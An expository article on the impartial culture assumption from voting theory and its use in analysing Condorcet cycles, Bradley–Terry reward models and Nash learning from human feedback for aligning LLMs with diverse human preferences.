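# The impartial culture assumption as a model of diverse human preferences over LLM responses

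## Rankings, majorities and reward models

The impartial culture assumption is a probability model from voting theory in which each voter independently draws a ranking of the candidates, with every possible ranking equally likely. Voting theorists have long used it to calculate how often majority rule produces contradictory results. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) brought it into research on large language models (LLMs) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In their study, the voters are people who judge a model's answers, and the candidates are the answers. In the first preprint, from March 2025, they present the assumption as reasonable for subjective prompts. In the revised version, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, they concede that it can be unrealistic.

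What hangs on the assumption depends on how developers use people's judgements, and on an old difficulty with majorities.

### From comparisons to a reward model

An LLM that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train it to do so more reliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts for the model to imitate. For each prompt, a labeller then ranked four to nine responses from the model.

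A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a labeller supplies six comparisons by ranking four responses and 36 by ranking nine. The next step uses only these comparisons. In many other projects, the labeller sees just two responses and picks the better one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

From the pairs the developers build a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $y \succ y'$ for "a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$". Then

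$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives odds of two to one, and a gap of ln 9 (about 2.2) gives nine to one. Chess ratings work in much the same way. To fit the model, developers adjust the rewards until the labellers' actual choices are as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

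$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the labeller chose and $y^-$ the one the labeller passed over. The penalty is small when the chosen response already has much the higher score, and it grows steadily when the order is wrong.

The reward model then takes the labellers' place. Developers generate responses, score them and tune the LLM towards high scores. Researchers call the LLM in this role a policy, $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give. The tuning maximises

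$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model before tuning, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. If tuning maximises the objective, each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$. A small $\tau$ magnifies small differences in reward. With $\tau = 0.01$, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. In the limit as $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the policy always gives the top-scoring response. Liu and colleagues work in that limit in the revised text, arguing that $\tau$ is typically small, so their conclusions about RLHF apply to a policy that fully maximises reward.

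Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which they considered quite high for such a complex task. A reward model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between two scores. If two thirds of the labellers firmly prefer one response and one third firmly prefer the other, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 2, the same as if every labeller wavered and picked the first response two times in three. Halpern and colleagues make this criticism more generally, objecting that the method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared judgement when the conflicts may reflect real differences in what people value.

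### Profiles and majorities

Voting theory describes preferences in more detail. For a prompt with n responses and m labellers, a ranking orders all n responses from best to worst, without ties. A labeller who has a ranking is consistent in the sense that if they place $y_1$ above $y_2$ and $y_2$ above $y_3$, they also place $y_1$ above $y_3$. Three responses allow 3! = 6 rankings, and ten allow 3,628,800. The list of all m labellers' rankings for the prompt is called the profile.

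A profile is mostly theoretical. As Halpern and colleagues point out, real feedback covers a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of possible judges, so developers rarely know how each labeller would rank every response. Assuming that each person's preferences are strictly consistent is also an idealisation. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, mention long-standing research on whether individuals have circular preferences. Liu and colleagues assume in the revised text that they do not. This assumption favours reward models, because any circular preferences must then come from combining different people's rankings.

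Work on this subject uses two notions of "what most people prefer". The sample majority is the preference of more than half of the m labellers asked. The population preference is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers one response to another. The two can differ considerably. If the population splits exactly evenly on a pair of responses, the population preference is 0.5 and there is no population majority, yet any three labellers with strict rankings will split at least two to one and so produce a sample majority. The revised text uses the same symbol for both quantities, so the reader has to work out from context which one a statement concerns.

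Two further definitions, both based on majority preference, are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A Condorcet winning response is one that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. There can be at most one, because two such responses would each have to beat the other. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a looser definition that also allows a winner to tie with other responses.) A Condorcet cycle is a list of responses in which a majority prefers each response to the next, and the last to the first.

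### The three-labeller paradox

Three labellers and three responses are enough to produce a cycle. The table shows each labeller's ranking and which response they prefer in each of the three pairs.

| Labeller | Ranking | Prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$? | Prefers $y_2$ to $y_3$? | Prefers $y_3$ to $y_1$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$ | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | $y_2 \succ y_3 \succ y_1$ | no | yes | yes |
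| 3 | $y_3 \succ y_1 \succ y_2$ | yes | no | yes |
| Share saying yes | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Labellers 1 and 3 prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, labellers 1 and 2 prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and labellers 2 and 3 prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$, so each of these preferences has a majority. No response is a Condorcet winning response, because whichever one a developer picks, two of the three labellers prefer the same alternative. Each labeller in the table is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of labellers makes up each majority.

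No reward model can capture this profile, even under the weak definition that Liu and colleagues use. In the revised text, a reward "captures" a set of preferences if the response that a majority prefers always has the higher score, by any margin. The first majority requires $r(y_1) > r(y_2)$ and the second requires $r(y_2) > r(y_3)$, so $r(y_1) > r(y_3)$. But the third majority requires $r(y_3) > r(y_1)$. A larger neural network or more data would not help, because scores rank the responses and no ranking can match a cycle of majorities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this imposed order as the decisive disadvantage of Bradley–Terry and similar models.

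The Bradley–Terry formula asks for exact proportions as well, and its failure shows up as simple arithmetic. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a gap of ln 2, so the model would need

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = r(y_2) - r(y_3) = r(y_3) - r(y_1) = \ln 2.$$

The three differences on the left sum to zero, but the right-hand sides sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

No such problem arises for any single labeller. Munos and colleagues construct the same profile from private scores, which give each labeller a valid reward function. One labeller gives the three responses 9, 8 and 7, another gives them 4, 6 and 5, and the third gives them 2, 1 and 3. The average score is 5 for all three responses, so the averages do not show the two-to-one majorities.

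Something similar happens when developers fit a reward model to the cycle. Halpern and colleagues show that in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their Borda score, the probability that a person prefers the response to one drawn at random from the comparison set. In the three-way cycle, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. If all pairs appear equally often, every Borda score is one half and all three rewards are equal. The fitted model therefore predicts even odds on every pair, although the labellers divide two to one on each.

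The tie can break when developers sample some responses more often than others. If $y_3$ makes up half of the responses drawn for comparison, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ a quarter each, the Borda scores (counting a response against itself as an even split) become roughly 0.46 for $y_1$, 0.54 for $y_2$ and 0.50 for $y_3$. The labellers' preferences are the same, but $y_2$ now leads because it does well against $y_3$, the response sampled most often. A policy tuned with a very small $\tau$ would then give $y_2$ nearly every time. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the rewards it assigns depend on which responses the developers sampled.

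A profile can contain a cycle and still have a winner, so the probability of a cycle and the probability of a winner are separate quantities. If all three labellers put a fourth response, $y_4$, first, the cycle among $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ remains and no score can reproduce all the majorities, but $y_4$ is a Condorcet winning response and a reward model can place it on top. The revised text contains a closer contest of the same kind, in which the fourth response beats the others with 53, 52 and 51 percent while the other three still form a cycle.

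### Keeping the pairwise preferences

If the trouble comes from squeezing pairwise preferences into single scores, one remedy is to leave them as pairs. Munos and colleagues proposed this under the name Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses at once and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Such a model can represent a cycle without strain. Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response to the other's. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent,

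$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a more stable training procedure, also tried on LLMs.

In the three-labeller cycle, a policy that always gives $y_1$ loses two times in three to an opponent that always gives $y_3$, and the other two responses have the same weakness. A policy that gives each response a third of the time avoids this. Against any single response, it is equally likely to give the same response and tie, to give one that wins with probability 2/3, or to give one that wins with probability 1/3. Its average win rate is therefore one half, counting a tie as half a win. This policy is a mixed strategy because it gives positive probability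 to more than one response. When a Condorcet winning response exists, the equilibrium is to always give that response, which is a pure strategy because it uses only one response.

Munos and colleagues argue that mixing responses serves a divided public better. In their example, there are three types of people, each with a firm view on one pair of responses and no view on the other two pairs. The first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second $y_1$ to $y_3$ and the third $y_3$ to $y_2$. The first type makes up 30 percent of the population and the others 35 percent each. The best Bradley–Terry reward puts $y_1$ slightly ahead, so a policy that maximises reward gives everybody $y_1$. The NLHF equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 35 percent of the time each and $y_3$ the remaining 30 percent. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third of the population, the reward-maximising policy switches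 from $y_1$ to $y_2$, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. The example does not settle whether people are better served by varied answers than by one predictable answer.

### Why the distribution of rankings matters

These constructed examples prove that cycles can occur, but a developer deciding between a reward model and NLHF would also want to know how often they do, which depends on who the labellers are. Suppose everyone in a population holds one of the three rankings in the table, in shares $p$, $q$ and $s$, and a developer asks three people at random. If any two of them hold the same ranking, that ranking determines the majority on every pair and there is no cycle. A cycle appears only when all three differ, which happens with probability $6pqs$. This probability is 22 percent with equal shares, just under 5 percent with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and zero if everyone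 holds the same ranking.

The frequency of cycles therefore depends on how rankings are distributed. Researchers could in principle estimate the distribution from data, but ten responses already allow more than three and a half million rankings, and an LLM can produce far more than ten responses to a prompt. Theorists instead assume a distribution and calculate the frequency from it. The simplest assumption, called impartial culture, gives every ranking of n responses the same probability, 1/n!.

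## What the impartial culture assumption says

Under impartial culture (IC), each of the m labellers independently draws one strict ranking of the n responses to a prompt, and all n! possible rankings are equally likely. Each ranking therefore has probability 1/24 when there are four responses and 1/362,880 when there are nine. The assumption applies to one prompt at a time and does not restrict how a labeller's rankings for different prompts are related.

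Because the labellers draw independently, their probabilities multiply, and every profile has probability $(1/n!)^m$. IC therefore amounts to assuming that all $(n!)^m$ profiles are equally likely, so probabilities can be found by counting. For example, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is the number of profiles that contain a cycle divided by the total number of profiles.

The definition combines three conditions, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

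Each labeller has a *complete strict ranking*, meaning they rank all n responses without ties. Otherwise, a labeller could choose between each pair of responses by tossing a coin, and might end up with circular preferences.

The impartial culture assumption also says that labellers' rankings are independent, so knowing one labeller's ranking doesn't help predict another's. This doesn't follow from every ranking being equally likely. If a single ranking is picked at random and every labeller holds it, each labeller, considered alone, is still equally likely to have any of the n! rankings, but the labellers always agree and never produce a cycle.

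*Uniformity* means that every ranking is equally likely. If 80 percent of a large population hold the same ranking, labellers drawn from it at random meet the other two conditions but not this one. The Luce model builds each ranking from the top down, using a weight for each response. Its labellers also meet the other two conditions, but they meet this one only if all the weights are equal.

Under IC, every labeller has a definite order of preference and may feel strongly about it. Uniformity means that each order is equally common in the population, not that the labellers are indifferent.

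### Where the assumption comes from

The idea goes back to the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud and to Guilbaud (1952), *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*. He considered three options and a number of voters that grows without limit, and gave the probability that majority preferences form a cycle as

$$1 - \frac{3}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.0877.$$

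In *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, which introduces the first complete English translation, Monjardet writes that English-speaking scholars cited the paper mainly for this formula. Guilbaud did not prove it, as Gehrlein (1983) notes in *Condorcet's Paradox*, a review of what was then known about how often cycles occur.

In the mid-1960s, Campbell and Tullock, and then Klahr, estimated such probabilities by computer simulation. In 1968, Mark Garman and Morton Kamien, and separately Richard Niemi and Herbert Weisberg, used exact methods to work out the many-voter limit for larger numbers of candidates. The name "impartial culture" appears to come from Garman and Kamien's paper, *The Paradox of Voting: Probability Calculations*. A "culture" is a probability distribution over rankings, and an impartial culture gives every ranking the same probability. By 1976, Gehrlein and Fishburn's *Condorcet's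 Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles* mentioned the term as the usual name for the assumption that every profile is equally likely. Liu and colleagues cite Guilbaud for the condition in their revised text, which is correct for the idea but probably not for the name.

These theorists had in mind elections with few candidates and many voters, which is why many of their results concern the limit of infinitely many voters. Preference data for language models often come from few labellers, with a practically unlimited supply of responses. IC is defined the same way in both settings, but a formula for one may not hold in the other.

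### Pairs of responses

For any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, swapping their positions matches each ranking that has $y_1$ above $y_2$ with exactly one that has $y_2$ above $y_1$. Each preference therefore appears in half of the n! rankings, so the population preference is 1/2 for every pair. Two randomly drawn labellers agree about a given pair half the time, because both prefer $y_1$ with probability 1/4 and both prefer $y_2$ with the same probability.

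A population described by IC therefore has no majority preference between any two responses, and any cycle among the sample majorities comes from which labellers the developer happened to ask. Another group from the same population could easily produce a different cycle, or none.

Each comparison is evenly balanced, but the comparisons within one labeller's ranking depend on one another. Under IC, a labeller prefers $y_1$ to both $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probability 1/3, because each of the three responses is equally likely to be the labeller's favourite among them. If the two comparisons were independent, the probability would be 1/4. A labeller who prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ will also prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ with probability 2/3, since the first preference is some evidence that $y_1$ ranks high. In general, a labeller prefers a response to k given others with probability 1/(k+1). With nine responses,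 each has a 1 in 9 chance of coming first, compared with 1 in 256 if its eight comparisons were independent.

*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) expresses this dependence as a correlation. A comparison scores +1 if the labeller prefers the response named first and −1 otherwise. For "$y_1$ over $y_2$" and "$y_1$ over $y_3$", the two scores match in four of the six possible orders of the three responses and differ in two, so the average of their product is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. Each score has mean zero and variance one, so their correlation is also 1/3. The correlation between "$y_1$ over $y_2$" and "$y_2$ over $y_3$" is −1/3. Comparisons with no response in common, such as $y_1$ with $y_2$ and $y_3$ with $y_4$, are independent.

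Ranking responses by random scores also satisfies IC. Suppose each labeller draws a score for every response independently from a single continuous distribution, then sorts the responses from highest to lowest. Ties have probability zero and no response has an advantage, so all n! orders are equally likely, whatever the shape of the distribution. IC restricts only the order, so one labeller's scores may lie far apart and another's close together. If one response's scores came from a higher distribution than the rest, however, rankings with that response near the top would be more likely than the others, and IC would fail.

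If a developer discards some of the responses, the scores of the rest are still independent draws from one distribution, so the remaining responses also satisfy IC. The probability that three particular responses form a cycle is therefore the same whether the labellers ranked only those three or ranked them among a hundred.

A population can split evenly on every pair without satisfying IC. If half the people rank the responses $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$ and the other half hold the reverse order, every pair divides 50–50, as under IC. Yet in any odd-numbered group of labellers, a majority holds one of the two rankings, and that ranking decides all three pairs, so a cycle can never occur. Gehrlein calls any distribution in which each ranking is as common as its reverse a "dual culture". Both this polarised population and IC qualify, and for three options dual cultures are the only distributions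 that split evenly on every pair. A developer who asks each labeller for just one comparison could not tell the polarised population from IC, even with unlimited data.

### Three labellers and three responses

The smallest case that allows a cycle has three labellers and three responses. Each labeller has 3! = 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

To count the cyclic ones, consider the cycle in which majorities prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$. Each of these three preferences needs the support of at least two labellers, so the cycle needs at least six supporting votes. A labeller with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the preferences, because supporting all three would be circular, so three labellers can supply at most six votes. The cycle therefore occurs only if each labeller supports exactly two preferences and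 each preference has exactly two supporters, which means that each labeller opposes a different one.

Only the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$ supports the first two preferences and opposes the third. The other two combinations likewise correspond to $y_2 \succ y_3 \succ y_1$ and $y_3 \succ y_1 \succ y_2$. Each labeller must hold a different one of these three rankings, as in the three-labeller paradox, and there are 3! = 6 ways to assign them. The cycle in the opposite direction adds another six profiles, so 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

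Considering the labellers in turn gives the same answer. The first labeller's ranking always belongs to one of the two sets of three rankings that can produce a cycle. For a cycle, the second labeller must hold one of the other two rankings in that set, which has probability 2/6, and the third must hold the last one, which has probability 1/6. The probability of a cycle is therefore 2/6 × 1/6 = 1/18.

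With three responses and an odd number of labellers, a cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winning response. If no cycle exists, the majority preferences put the responses in order, and the first beats the other two. With four or more responses, one response can beat all the others even when there is a cycle among those others.

### The limit with many labellers

The probability rises with the number of labellers. The values that Gehrlein and Fishburn tabulate imply that it is 6.9 percent with five labellers, 7.8 percent with nine and 8.2 percent with 15. It levels off at Guilbaud's 8.77 percent.

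To derive the limit, we score each labeller on three comparisons: $y_1$ over $y_2$, $y_2$ over $y_3$ and $y_3$ over $y_1$. The score is +1 if the labeller prefers the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. The sum of all m labellers' scores on one comparison is the margin in votes. A cycle occurs when the three margins are all positive or all negative.

Each margin is the sum of m independent scores with mean zero and variance one, so it has mean zero and variance m. Its typical size is about $\sqrt{m}$ votes, which is around ten votes among 101 labellers and around 100 votes, or one percent of the total, among 10,001. Majorities become proportionally thinner as the group grows, but an odd number of labellers always produces a majority on each pair.

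The correlations do not change with the size of the group. Any two of a labeller's three scores have correlation −1/3, because the comparisons are arranged head to tail around the cycle. Adding m independent labellers multiplies both the covariance and the variance by m, so the correlation between two margins is also −1/3, however large m is. By the central limit theorem, the three margins, divided by $\sqrt{m}$, approach a joint normal distribution with these correlations. For three normal variables with mean zero and the same correlation ρ between each two, the probability that all three are positive is

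$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{4\pi}\arcsin\rho.$$

If ρ were zero this would be 1/8, the chance that three coins all land heads. With ρ = −1/3 it is only 0.0439. The probability that all three margins are negative is the same, and the two together give

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.0877,$$

which is equal to Guilbaud's expression.

Harrison-Trainor compares this figure with a naive guess. Three pairs of responses have eight possible patterns of majorities, of which six are consistent orders and two are cycles. If all eight were equally likely, cycles would occur a quarter of the time. In fact, each consistent order has probability 0.152 and each cycle 0.0439. Cycles are rarer because every labeller has a consistent ranking. A labeller's three scores around the cycle always sum to +1 or −1, since nobody with a ranking can answer all three comparisons the same way,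 whereas three coin tosses could also sum to +3 or −3. The labellers' individual consistency therefore makes the majority preferences more likely to be consistent, even though the labellers have no shared opinion about the responses.

### Impartial anonymous culture

Impartial anonymous culture (IAC), another model from voting theory, assigns different probabilities to profiles. Without the labellers' identities, a profile is just a count of how many labellers hold each ranking. Under IAC, every possible set of these counts is equally likely.

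This is a different assumption because some sets of counts correspond to many more profiles than others. If three labellers all hold $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$, there is only one possible profile, but if they hold three different rankings, those rankings can be assigned to them in six ways. With three labellers and three responses, there are 216 profiles but only 56 sets of counts.

| Labellers' rankings | Profiles | Probability under IC | Sets of counts | Probability under IAC |
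|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6 | 2.8% | 6 | 10.7% |
| Two the same, one different | 90 | 41.7% | 30 | 53.6% |
| All different | 120 | 55.6% | 20 | 35.7% |
| All different and forming a cycle | 12 | 5.6% | 2 | 3.6% |

The cases in the last row are a subset of those in the row above. In both models, one in ten of the cases with three different rankings is cyclic. IAC gives fewer cycles because the labellers are more likely to share a ranking. For larger groups, Gehrlein and Fishburn similarly attribute the difference to IC putting more weight on profiles in which the rankings have roughly equal support, which are more prone to cycles.

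Like IC, IAC assumes strict rankings and treats them symmetrically, so with three responses, any single labeller is equally likely to hold each of the six possible rankings. But labellers' rankings are not independent under IAC. A second labeller shares the first one's ranking with probability 2/7, compared with 1/6 under IC.

This dependence can arise without the labellers influencing one another, because IAC also describes independent labellers drawn from an unknown population. Suppose that a fixed but unknown share of the population holds each of the six rankings, and that we treat every possible set of six shares as equally likely. Labellers drawn at random then have exactly the IAC probabilities. The first labeller's ranking is evidence about the population, and so about the next labeller. Under IC, the shares are known to be one sixth each, so the first labeller's ranking gives no information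 about the next. Gehrlein reports proving the equivalence for the probability of a Condorcet winner among three options.

For three responses and an odd number m of labellers, Gehrlein and Fishburn derive an exact formula for the probability that IAC produces a winner:

$$\frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{(m+3)^2}{(m+2)(m+4)}.$$

As m grows, this falls to 15/16, so the probability of a cycle rises to 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

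The limits of 6.25 percent under IAC and 8.77 percent under IC are probabilities of different events. Under IAC, a very large sample closely resembles the population it came from, and a randomly chosen set of shares almost never splits a pair exactly in half, so the sample's majorities match the population's. The 6.25 percent is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen population has cyclic majority preferences. Under IC, the population is evenly split on every pair and has no cycle, and 8.77 percent is the chance that the small, accidental margins in a large sample form one.

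Liu and colleagues do not separate the two questions. In their revised text, they state the conditions that the shares of the six rankings must satisfy for majority preferences to be cyclic. They report a simulation in which approximately 6 percent of the possible sets of shares meet these conditions, and conclude that the probability of a cycle is not small even for three responses. Sampling evenly from the possible sets of shares, which form a simplex, is the unknown-population version of IAC, and the simulated 6 percent is a good estimate of the exact value, 1/16. But they do not name the model, and they then turn to larger numbers of responses, for which they assume IC. A reader could easily mistake the 6 percent for an IC result, especially because it is close to the IC value for three labellers, 5.6 percent. For a large group of labellers, the IC value, which is the one that matches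 the theorems, is 8.77 percent.

The difference between IC and IAC matters most when there are few responses. The models differ only in how often labellers hold identical rankings. When all the rankings are different, every possible combination of them is equally likely under both models. With n responses, two labellers share a ranking with probability 1/n! under IC and 2/(n! + 1) under IAC, and both probabilities become tiny as n grows. If 40 labellers ranked the same nine responses, the chance that at least two of them would give the same ranking is about 0.2 percent under IC and at most 0.43 percent under IAC. The probability of a cycle, or of any other event, can therefore differ by no more than half a percentage point between the two models.

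### A coin toss for every pair

The other model that Liu and colleagues discuss, which they attribute to a 1973 paper by Blin, does not use rankings. It assumes that the majority is equally likely to prefer either response in a pair, independently of all the other pairs.

The probability of a cycle is then easy to calculate. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and two possible results for each, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ equally likely patterns of majorities. A pattern has no cycle only if it matches one of the n! rankings. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore

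$$1 - \frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}.$$

For three responses, this probability is 1 − 6/8, or 25 percent, which is the naive guess that Harrison-Trainor's calculation corrects. The formula does not depend on the number of labellers. Even a single labeller who tossed a coin for each pair would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, whereas under IC a single labeller never does.

The table gives the probability of a cycle among three responses in each of the three models.

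| Labellers | IC | IAC | Coin toss for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.8% | 25% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 6.0% | 25% |
| Limit | 8.77% | 6.25% | 25% |

In the first preprint, Liu and colleagues present the coin-toss formula as the limit that IC approaches as the number of labellers grows, because they take the majority preferences on different pairs to become independent. Under IC, they do not. Adding labellers makes each margin more nearly normal but leaves the correlation between the margins of overlapping pairs at 1/3 or −1/3. Margins of disjoint pairs are uncorrelated, which perhaps makes the claim look plausible, but the three pairs in any three-response cycle all overlap.

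The error is large for small sets of responses. For three responses, the formula gives nearly three times the correct limit. For four, it gives a 62.5 percent probability of at least one cycle. The correct figure is about 26 percent, based on the limiting probability of 0.739 that Gehrlein quotes for majority preferences among four options containing no cycle under IC. The error shrinks as the number of responses grows, because the probability of at least one cycle approaches one in both models.

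Before Liu and colleagues, Gehrlein's review also associated Blin's result with IC, listing it as a proof that cycle-free majority preferences become vanishingly rare as the number of options grows. That conclusion holds for IC, although the coin-toss formula does not. In the revised text, Liu and colleagues call Blin's model unrealistic because it fixes every pairwise probability at 50–50 and does not require individuals to have consistent rankings. They no longer use its formula as the limit for IC. Instead, they use the rankings themselves to prove a lower bound on the probability of a cycle, which holds for three or more labellers.

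## The argument that subjective prompts produce uniform rankings

Voting theorists could adopt impartial culture for convenience, because no particular election depended on their calculations. Liu and colleagues draw conclusions from it about how developers train language models, so they need some reason to think that labellers' rankings resemble it. They offer one in the first preprint, from March 2025. Set out as numbered steps, their argument is:

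1. Several labellers each rank several responses to the same prompt.
2. The labellers' rankings are independent of one another.
3. When the prompt is subjective, a labeller's age, gender and cultural background shape which responses they prefer.
4. Because labellers differ in these ways, their rankings vary, and the variation can approach a uniform distribution over all possible rankings.
5. IC is therefore a reasonable assumption for such prompts.

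The argument covers only "certain prompts". *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from purely objective prompts, such as "When was Netflix founded?", to purely subjective ones, such as "What should I name my child?", with other requests falling anywhere in between. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports IC only towards the subjective end. A general conclusion about reward models would also require an estimate of how many prompts are near that end.

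The revised text drops this defence. Liu and colleagues now call the uniform distribution a strong assumption that can be unrealistic in practice, but they keep IC as a mathematical starting point. They also add results for the Luce model, in which some responses can be more popular than others. The original argument is still worth examining because its first three steps are plausible and can easily seem to imply the fourth.

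### Rankings without ties, labellers without contact

OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so the first step describes at least some real projects. In projects where labellers see only two responses, the ranking is the order they would give if asked for one.

The requirement that rankings have no ties is harder to meet. A parent considering nine names might have two favourites, dislike one, and have no opinion about the other six. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) cites simulations by Jones and colleagues in which all rankings, including those with ties, were equally likely. With three candidates and 1,000,001 voters, a cycle appeared 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when ties were not allowed.

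If a developer forbids ties, the parent must put the other six names in some order. Choosing that order at random pushes the collected rankings towards uniformity. In the extreme case, nobody prefers any response to another, everyone ranks them at random, and the data satisfy IC exactly. But then age, gender and culture have no effect on the rankings, and a cycle among the majorities does not override anyone's real preference.

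Independence is easier to defend than uniformity. If a developer draws labellers at random from a large population and they work separately, their rankings are independent whatever that population prefers. Shared instructions need not change this. If every labeller reads a guideline that favours concise answers, those answers will rise in everybody's ranking, which breaks uniformity. But among people who have read the guideline, one labeller's ranking still doesn't help predict another's. Independence fails if labellers confer, or if the developer picks one town at random and hires everybody from there.

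### From varied backgrounds to equal frequencies

Few people would dispute that background shapes preferences on subjective questions. If it does, people with similar backgrounds should tend to have similar rankings, so rankings should cluster, with some much more common than others.

Background can matter under IC only if the preferences of different groups cancel out exactly. Suppose the population consists of $G$ groups of equal size, and let $p_g(R)$ be the share of group $g$ that holds ranking $R$. Uniformity requires

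$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g(R) = \frac{1}{n!} \quad \text{for every ranking } R.$$

Since no share can be negative, a ranking's share in any group is at most $G/n!$. With two groups and nine responses, the limit is 2 in 362,880. For one percent of a group to hold the same ranking of nine responses, the population would need at least 3,629 groups.

That test is rather strict, because any one ranking of nine responses is likely to be rare even among like-minded people. Comparing two responses at a time is fairer. Suppose half the population is under 40, and 80 percent of this half prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Under impartial culture, the whole population must split evenly on this pair, so exactly 20 percent of the older half must prefer $y_1$. The two halves must also offset each other on every other pair, and nothing about age would make them do so.

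A defender of the argument could reply that nobody belongs to just one group, and that the combined effect of age, gender, culture, education, mood and many other influences on a person's ranking might look random. Many small, independent influences do blur the boundaries between clusters, but they don't give every response the same average appeal. Suppose people's scores for two responses are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. If one response's average score is half a standard deviation higher, about 64 percent of people prefer it.

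Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, illustrates the problem with a group of friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. Some rentals are better than others, so rankings that place those near the top are more common. Similar rentals also tend to be close together in a person's ranking, because someone who likes beaches will rank most beach rentals highly and someone who likes hiking will do the same for mountain rentals. Responses to a prompt also differ in quality, and some are more alike than others. Numerous personal influences would produce IC if the responses were equally appealing on average and all pairs were equally similar, but diversity among labellers does not make either condition true.

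In the fourth step, Liu and colleagues claim only that the variation *can* approach uniformity. This is true, since a population with uniform rankings is possible. But to show that IC is reasonable for a type of prompt, they would need evidence that rankings usually come close to uniform.

### Diverse and polarised populations

A population can split evenly on every pair of responses without having uniform rankings. Suppose again that half the population ranks three responses $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$ and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, as under IC, but an odd number of labellers can never produce a cycle, because one camp always has the majority.

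Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, regard the two-camp population as perfectly polarised and a population with uniform rankings as perfectly diverse. They point out that a common index of agreement does not distinguish the two populations, because it is 0 for both. The index is the absolute difference between the shares of people who prefer each response in a pair, averaged over all pairs.

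They therefore propose a separate index of polarisation. It defines the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The first step is to find the single ranking with the smallest average distance from people's own rankings. The second is to find the two rankings that make this average smallest when each person's distance is measured from the closer one. The index measures how much the average falls between the two steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

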